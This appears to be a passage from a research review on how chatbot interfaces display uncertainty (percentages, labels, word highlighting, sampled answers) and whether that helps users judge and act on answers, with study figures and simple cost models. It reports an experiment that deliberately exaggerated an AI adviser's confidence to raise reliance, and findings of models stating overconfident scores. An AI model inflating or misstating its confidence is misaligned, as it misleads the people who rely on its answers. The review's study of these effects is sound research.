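A chatbot's interface can show an estimate of certainty with an answer, as a percentage, a label or colored text, without changing the answer's wording. So far there is little evidence that this works better than hedging in words. In the largest experiment, high and low confidence indicators changed people's ratings only slightly, with no clear difference between numbers and words. Highlighting has helped people catch errors, but mainly when it marked the actual mistake and they could check it in seconds.

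### Five indicators on one answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer to 5,151 US adults who regularly use generative AI. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

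Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), a small label reading high or low confidence, the same message in a more prominent bubble, or icons of sources. Another group saw the icons with confident or doubtful wording, such as a remark that few sources listed the same instructions. The researchers paired both high and low indicators with right and wrong answers, so the indicators were unrelated to correctness. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust from 1 to 5, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

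The table gives the main effects as $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The first value is calculated from the published averages.

| Comparison | Rating | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| High against low confidence | Accuracy (3.77 against 3.62) | 0.17 |
| Right against wrong answer | Accuracy (3.78 against 3.63) | 0.16 |
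| Confidence label against percentage | Trust | 0.13 |
| Source icons against percentage | Trust | 0.16 |
| Right against wrong answer, once people knew which it was | Trust | 1.94 |

Answers marked as low confidence still got an average rating well above the middle of the scale. The effect of showing high rather than low confidence did not differ significantly between formats, so there is no evidence here that "30%" warns people better than a sentence telling them to double-check. The kind of indicator accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in accuracy ratings and 0.3% in trust. No indicator changed trust significantly compared with showing no indicator.

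Even a perfect indicator would have done little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, the difference between right and wrong answers corresponds to an AUC of about .55. A high indicator on every right answer and a low one on every wrong answer would have raised that to about .59. These figures probably understate how well one person would do over many answers, because they compare ratings from different people, some of whom rate more generously than others.

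The experiment's design may partly explain the weak response. Participants looked at a single screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study an indicator. They also couldn't learn whether this chatbot's high-confidence answers were usually right.

The differences between indicators disappeared once participants were told whether the answer was right. This is unsurprising, because indicators are meant to predict this, and people who already know don't need a prediction. Outside an experiment, users often never find out, so the result doesn't show that indicators are useless to them.

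Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after high-confidence indicators and by 0.41 after low ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error especially harshly, and recommend cautious indicators. But the larger fall may be partly because people who saw a high indicator tended to start with more trust, so their trust could fall further.

People also rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, regardless of which indicator was used. The researchers attribute this to the higher stakes, but every medical answer also ended by advising the user to consult a professional, which may have sounded like a hedge.

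### What does "85%" mean?

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them possible designs. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what the numbers measured. Some switched between interpretations during the same interview. The table applies four of their interpretations to an answer with ten claims and a confidence score of 90%.

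| Interpretation of "90%" | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is correct | Nine out of ten such answers are correct |
| Share of the answer that is correct | About one of the ten claims is wrong |
| Agreement with the source | About nine claims match the source, which could itself be wrong |
| Sign that the system has checked the answer | There is little need to check it again |

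Whether a score applies to each claim or to the whole answer matters a lot for long answers. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A reader who took the 90% to cover the whole answer would be far too confident in it. The last interpretation is the most dangerous, because readers treat an estimate of risk as a reason not to check.

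People who agree on what a confidence score means may still act on it differently. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), participants who had seen a model's confidence scores described their own rules for using them. One became very skeptical below 50%. Another investigated answers below 45%, while a third became comfortable with anything above 40%, so the two would have responded differently to a score of 43%. A fourth mostly ignored the scores and relied on the AI when they had no idea of the answer.

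Explaining the score is an obvious remedy, and several interviewees asked for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI displayed high certainty than when it displayed low certainty, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change how confident they were. The explanations might still have helped people understand the certainty level, but confidence ratings don't measure that.

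In a survey of 1,000 US users, also by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about medical advice, and 42% said the same for role-playing and entertainment. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. Respondents more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Sources give readers something to verify, and they improved discrimination in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

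### The whole answer, each step or each word

A single score can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays on 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could also open links or search the web. One group saw no estimate of uncertainty, and each of the other three saw a different display.

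| Display | What people saw | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A bar with one percentage | A percentage stated by the model |
| Each step | A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage | Percentages stated by the model, then adjusted |
| Each word | Darker red behind less probable words | Token probabilities |

Only the word display used token probabilities to measure internal confidence. For a word made of several tokens, the researchers subtracted the geometric mean of the token probabilities from 1. A word with three tokens at probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 would have an uncertainty of $1 - (0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8)^{1/3}$, or 29%.

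The next table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model. The AUC column is calculated from the other two.

| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | .655 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | .608 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | .651 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | .657 |

Highlighting words raised people's overall agreement with the answers from 67% to 73%. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so people accepted more answers without getting better at telling which were right. This is possibly because most words in a fluent sentence are easy to predict, so an answer can look mostly certain even when its central claim is false. The evidence for the increase is modest, since it was barely statistically significant and the study made many comparisons.

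People checked less when they saw the step display. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display itself as a kind of verification. The display hardly changed how much people agreed with the model.

Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The AUC for the whole-answer score was only about one and a half standard errors lower than without a display, which is weak evidence of harm. None of the displays significantly changed people's confidence in the model's answers, but the whole-answer and step displays made people less confident in their own answers.

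The source of the estimate, the graphic and the layout all changed along with the level of detail, so this result doesn't show that detail itself raises agreement or discourages checking. Villavicencio and colleagues defend changing them together as realistic, because each level calls for its own method. One way to separate the causes would be to show the same token-based estimate once as a bar and once as highlighting.

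The stated percentages may also have been unreliable. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words and in 80% when it chose a number on a scale. If other models behave similarly, a number could look more precise than a sentence but be a less accurate guide to the model's uncertainty.

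### When does highlighting help?

Highlighting had a much larger effect in an early experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. In it, 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3 to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some participants saw measurements in red if the token probability was 50% or less, and in green if it was higher. Others saw only the red highlights, and the rest saw no highlights.

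In the third task, the first response often gave a wrong measurement, which the highlighting marked in red. Without highlighting, 26% of people chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colors and 53% of those who saw red alone. The improvement came largely from people who noticed the red number and asked again.

The conditions were unusually favorable because the researchers had picked a question where the model tended to be both wrong and unsure, so the highlight marked the error. They had also given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in that task, so anyone who asked a follow-up question was likely to get the right number within seconds, whereas a user with a medical question may search for several minutes and still not know whom to believe.

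Later results with GPT-4o were weaker. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice that could be good or bad, and answered again. In one condition, words with a token probability below about 37% appeared in red, and those between about 37% and 61% in pink.

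On the logic questions, highlighting helped people keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. They also followed good advice somewhat less often, but this drop was not significant. The rate at which people followed good advice, divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice, did not improve significantly with highlighting. It did improve with a fixed reminder to verify the information, even though the same reminder appeared under every answer. There were only two logic questions, so the reminder's advantage could depend on the particular questions. Neither highlighting nor the reminder helped on the bean task.

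The choice of what to highlight may matter as much as the choice to highlight at all. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with AI code suggestions. Some highlights marked the least probable tokens, and others marked the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would edit. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked likely edits. An unusual variable name can have a low probability without being a mistake, so highlighting likely edits is probably more useful than displaying the model's raw probabilities.

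### Finding the doubtful parts of a long answer

Readers of a long answer have to decide which parts to check. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read text that a small open model had written, including biographies and accounts of events and scientific ideas. Readers doubted single dates, whole paragraphs and sometimes the relation between two sentences, as when a text said that something had been observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. They often hesitated over how much text to mark. They asked to see the most important doubts first instead of all of them at once.

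The resulting system estimates the chance that each word, sentence or passage has factual support. For these parts, it sets

$$\text{priority} = 1 - P(\text{supported})$$

and lists the most doubtful ones first. A card explains what might be wrong with each and suggests a way to check it. The system also flags possible contradictions between parts of the text.

Mei and colleagues compared it with a simpler display that used the same estimator to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people each used both displays. They could make up to five checks on each answer before passing it on to an imagined teammate.

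| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first two differences were significant. The third was not, but 18 people are too few to rule out a real improvement in judgement. Both displays used the same estimator, so the result suggests that ranking and explaining doubts makes a signal more useful than labelling every sentence does. The study had no condition without a display, so it can't show whether the sentence labels helped at all.

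Such guidance could also make people neglect the rest of the text. Six participants worried about fragmented reading or a weaker grasp of the whole answer, and one said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had left unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume unmarked text has been checked. It adds that methods based on agreement among samples give their lowest uncertainty to confident hallucinations, where a model repeats the same false claim every time. A display that uses these methods may therefore miss the errors that sound most assured.

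People who trust a model less do not necessarily rely on it less. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people asked about research papers using an interface that matched claims in the model's answers to evidence. They reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface ($d = 0.44$), but did not rely on its output significantly less.

### Ten answers instead of one

Instead of a score, an interface could show several sampled answers so that users can see how much the answers agree. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested this with 19 people, nearly all graduate students. Each saw one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages in matching colors. The study found no significant differences between the three formats in trust, workload or how human the model seemed. With so few people,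 it could have missed even a fairly large effect.

In interviews, several participants took agreement between the model's answers as a sign of reliability. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Disagreement was harder to interpret. One person concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, while another saw the extra facts in differing answers as evidence of knowledge. A third person thought the variation made the model seem more human.

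Agreement among responses can also mislead. In one question, Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The task is to identify who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but in a set of ten responses printed in the paper, eight open by naming Keira. Readers who went with the majority would have been wrong. They could have caught the error by reading the explanations, since some of the eight contradict their own opening, but this takes more effort than counting answers and works only when the explanations contain such contradictions.

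### Does showing the number close the gap?

In principle, readers could close both gaps by adopting the model's internal confidence as their own estimate. In practice, people seem to give the number little weight. Suppose participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues had simply copied the displayed percentage onto the five-point accuracy scale. Raising it from 30% to 85% would then have raised their rating by

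$$(0.85 - 0.30) \times 4 = 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

The actual difference between high and low indicators was 0.15 points, about 7% of that. The comparison is rough, because the 0.15 averages over percentages, labels, bubbles and wording, and people may not use the scale evenly. It still suggests that showing readers a number does little to make them adopt it.

Showing users the model's internal confidence as a score would close the gap, but it would also pass on any errors in that confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people who saw overconfident scores noticed that they were too high. People who saw the overconfident scores adopted the AI's suggestions 70% of the time and had a misuse rate of 41%, compared with 57% and 28% for people who saw well-calibrated scores. Most users evidently can't tell whether a score is accurate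 by looking at it, so developers would have to test its calibration on the kinds of questions users ask.

For now, displaying a percentage mostly replaces the problem of interpreting prose with the problem of interpreting a number. A clearer label might reduce the ambiguity. An interface could replace "85% confident" with "85 of the last 100 answers with this score were correct" and say whether "correct" refers to the main claim or to everything in the text. This wording would make clear that the system hasn't already checked the answer. None of these experiments tested such a label, and developers could use it honestly only if they kept checking whether the system's answers were correct.

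## Does a smaller gap lead people to better decisions?

A smaller gap leads to better decisions only when people can do something useful with their doubts. Someone may realize that an answer is probably wrong but accept it anyway, or reject it and choose another wrong answer. In some experiments, people became better at judging a model's accuracy, and even at relying on it appropriately, without getting more answers right.

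### Better judgements, same answers

In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants usually kept the model's answer. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Overall, people using GPT-3.5 answered 51% of questions correctly and the model 52%. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence improved people's ratings but not their answers.

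The researchers attribute this to a lack of independent knowledge. Suppose the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right. If it is wrong, a reader who rejects it has a probability $q$ of picking the right answer from the remaining options. Rejecting it improves the reader's chances only if

$$(1-p)\,q > p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

A reader who guesses among the three remaining options has a $q$ of 1/3, so rejecting the model's answer helps only if $p$ is below 0.25. But a model's internal confidence in its chosen letter never falls below 0.25. If that confidence is well calibrated, a reader with no knowledge of the subject should never overrule the model, however doubtful it sounds.

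The participants had some relevant knowledge. The model was wrong on 61% of the questions where they overruled it, and they found the right answer to 54% of those (33/61). At that rate ($q$ = 0.54), overruling the model helps only when its chance of being right is below 35%. The model's internal confidence was that low on few questions in the experiment, so even perfect communication of that confidence could have improved few answers.

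The experiment also gave people few ways to act on their doubts. They had to pick an option using only their own knowledge and the model's response. For the trivia questions, the researchers didn't ask people to answer at all, to keep them from looking up the answers.

### When is a calibrated signal worth having?

Outside an experiment, people who doubt an answer can look it up, ask someone else or do without it. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$, and that checking costs $c$ and always reveals the right answer. Accepting an answer unchecked costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so checking pays when

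$$(1-p)L > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a mistake costs 10 dollars and a check costs 3, it pays to check every answer with less than a 70% chance of being right.

The perfectly calibrated model from the first example has an internal confidence of 80% in half its answers and 40% in the rest. Ana still gives every answer a 90% chance of being right, and Ben still gives every answer 60%. A third user, Eva, knows the model's confidence in each answer. The table shows each user's average loss per answer when a mistake costs 10 dollars.

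| Cost of a check | Ana | Ben | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 7.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When a check costs 3 dollars, Ana accepts everything and pays for the 40% of answers that are wrong. Ben checks everything. Eva checks only the doubtful half and loses 2 dollars on average on each answer she accepts. Knowing which answers are doubtful gives her an advantage over Ben only when a check costs between 2 and 6 dollars. Both should check everything if checks cost less than that, and nothing if they cost more.

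Ben's better calibration also saves him money compared with Ana, but only when a check costs between 1 and 4 dollars. Closing the calibration gap can therefore be useful even if people still can't tell right answers from wrong ones, as long as it changes what they do. It may not change what they do when the stakes are very high. If a mistake costs 1,000 dollars and a check costs 10, every answer below 99% confidence needs checking, whether the model's confidence is 40% or 80%.

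Many checks fail. If a check finds the right answer to a wrongly answered question with probability $r$, and otherwise leaves the person with the model's answer, it pays only when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{rL}.$$

When a mistake costs $10 and a check costs $3, a check that catches every mistake is worth making only if the answer is less than 70% likely to be correct. If the check catches only half of mistakes, that threshold falls to 40%. A check that catches only a quarter of them is never worth its cost.

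Easy checking may be why even randomly placed first-person hedges improved accuracy on the medical questions described earlier.

### Confidence scores and complementary knowledge

People who can make a reasonable prediction themselves might benefit more from knowing when a model is unsure. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation. They made a prediction, then decided whether to keep it or use a model's. Some also saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten the model was right about similar individuals.

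When people could see the model's confidence scores, they used its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, instead of about equally often at every level of confidence. But their final predictions were no more accurate than without the scores.

People working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. People were less accurate than the model at every level of the model's confidence. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so a low confidence score gave them no good reason to prefer their own prediction. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the model already.

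Even if people had done equally well on every kind of case, there was little to gain. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so a calibrated model would be right about 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the time. Suppose people were right 65% of the time in every band. The best policy would be to trust themselves in the lowest band and the model in the others, which gives

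$$\frac{0.65 + 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.95}{5} = 0.77.$$

That is only two points better than always following the model, and nine people per condition were too few to detect a gain that small.

A larger gain would require people who do especially well on the cases that are hard for the model. The researchers tried to give participants this advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from the model in half the conditions and telling participants so. This made little difference, probably because the model was almost as accurate without it (83% against 84% on a general test). A doctor who can examine the patient may have a much greater advantage over a model that is given only the notes.

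### Does believing the score mean acting on it?

People may also believe a confidence score without changing what they do. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, had 1,224 people predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. For each case, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and its confidence, then made a final prediction and estimated the chance that the model was right. After 20 cases, they learned how accurate the model had been on those cases, then judged 20 more.

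The table shows how three kinds of information affected results on the second set of cases. The values are differences between group averages, in standard deviations ($d$). Switching means adopting the model's prediction after initially disagreeing with it.

| Information about the model | Belief that it was right | Switching to its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 80–100% against 50–80% | 0.56 | No reliable effect |
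| Stated accuracy of 90% against 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy on the first 20 cases, 95% against 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The scores thus had the largest effect on belief, while the model's record had by far the largest effect on behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest one possible reason, which is that people switch only when their belief passes some threshold. If someone follows the model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, raising their estimate from 65% to 72% doesn't change their decision. Participants may also have repeated the score they had just seen, since they gave their own estimates on the same scale.

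Scores affected reliance in the census experiment but not in the dating experiment, perhaps because participants in the census experiment saw scores from the whole range and could rely more on predictions with high ones. Each participant in the dating experiment saw only high scores or only low ones. The analysis compared these two groups, so it doesn't show whether people relied more on their model's higher-confidence predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest instead that confidence matters more when people have no other information about a model's performance. That explanation seems less likely, because participants in the census experiment also learned after every case whether the model had been right.

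### Can exaggerated confidence help?

If people ignore good advice too often, making it sound surer could improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using two-option questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes. People answered on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then revise their answer. The advice was presented as coming from an AI, but it was the average of earlier participants' answers and was roughly calibrated. Across the tasks, it was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for people alone. Even so, people changed their response only about half the time.

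The researchers trained a statistical model to predict these reactions and used it to find the display that should produce the best final answers. The display never changes the recommended option. It adjusts confidence with the same kind of formula that Yeh and colleagues use to correct estimates before choosing a hedge, so it too affects calibration but not discrimination. Here, though, the adjustment exaggerates confidence. For example, with $w$ and $b$ both set to 1, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%.

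Among British participants, who answered the questions about paintings and cities, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher after advice with exaggerated confidence than after the original advice. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The combined results for British and American participants were statistically significant.

The exaggeration probably worked because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. In simulations, the gain fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. If the advice were less accurate than the people using it, the same exaggeration could easily do harm.

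Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the confidence was inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Their result is still a good counterexample to the idea that better calibration always leads to better decisions.

### The costs of misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt

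People who do learn the right answers may react badly to exaggerated confidence. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI was right. The 60 questions had fictional premises, so people had to rely on the AI's confidence score rather than prior knowledge. After each bet, they learned whether the AI had been right.

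For one group, the confidence scores were informative throughout. For two others, the scores were misleading on questions 11 to 15, where either wrong answers had scores of 70% to 100% or right answers had scores of 10% to 40%. The scores were informative again for the remaining 45 questions.

| Questions 11 to 15 | Later earnings per question |
|---|---|
| Informative scores | 5.2 cents |
| Right answers with low confidence | 4.2 cents |
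| Wrong answers with high confidence | 4.0 cents |

People who had seen the five confident errors bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the group with informative scores. Misplaced doubt reduced bets much less but lowered later earnings almost as much.

In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, people's judgement recovered before their willingness to bet did. In the last 20 questions, those who had seen five errors judged 90% of answers correctly, almost as many as those who had seen none (92%). But they bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 for those who had seen none. At 90% accuracy, each extra cent bet earns 0.8 cents on average, so their caution cost them money. Confident errors in mathematics also reduced bets on trivia, and vice versa.

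It is unclear how long such distrust would last in ordinary use. The experiment took under seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. Their game also made misplaced trust and misplaced distrust equally expensive. In cancer detection, they point out, a misdiagnosis is worse than having a doctor do the screening by hand, so excess caution is easier to justify.

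The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly when poorly placed hedges do more good than harm. Adding hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered acceptance of right choices by 18.5 percentage points and of wrong choices by 6.9 points. Only 36% of the choices were right, so in every 100 choices people would turn down about seven more right ones and accept about four fewer wrong ones. The hedges would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong choice were at least 1.5 times as harmful as turning down a right one. If the model were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, accepting a wrong choice would have to be at least 24 times as harmful.

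These ratios are only illustrative, because both changes in acceptance could be due to chance. Hedging some answers may also make people trust unhedged errors more. In the version with hedges, people accepted unhedged wrong choices 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the same choices in the version without hedges, but this difference could also be due to chance.

### What do users do outside the laboratory?

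In everyday use, people often continue the conversation without visibly questioning an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to an answer containing a checkable claim or recommendation. Users had shared these conversations publicly or agreed to release them for research, and the latest were from October 2025. A language model sorted the users' replies into three categories.

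| Category | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Checking | Asks for a source, grounds or confirmation |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or offers a correction |
| Accepting | Proceeds without doing either |

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers, and did so only slightly more often when an answer expressed uncertainty. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for those answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. If users normally checked 20 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 22 for every 100 they accepted when the answers expressed uncertainty.

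The study compared naturally occurring answers, so it can't establish what the wording caused. The researchers adjusted for topic, length, model and other features, but uncertain answers may still have concerned harder questions. They also identified uncertainty from lists of phrases, without knowing the model's internal confidence or whether the answer was right. Users could react weakly to hedges in general and still react more strongly to hedges that reliably mark errors.

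About 32% of the answers seemed to refer to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The phrase detector made mistakes, and some sources may be missing from the released records. Even so, users who wanted to verify a claim would often have had to find the evidence themselves.

Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In a tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned the answer more than 70% of the time. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%), perhaps because people who run code soon find out whether it works.

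Chat logs can't show how much of this behavior reflects belief. The records used by Biswas and Lin don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. A user who doubted an answer and confirmed it in a textbook looks the same as one who never doubted it. The analysis also leaves out answers that users didn't reply to, including the final answer in a conversation, which may be the one the user acted on. Users' challenges may also be mistaken, so more questioning doesn't necessarily mean more appropriate reliance. Someone may give an answer only a 60% chance of being right and reasonably proceed without checking, because checking would take more trouble than a mistake would cause.
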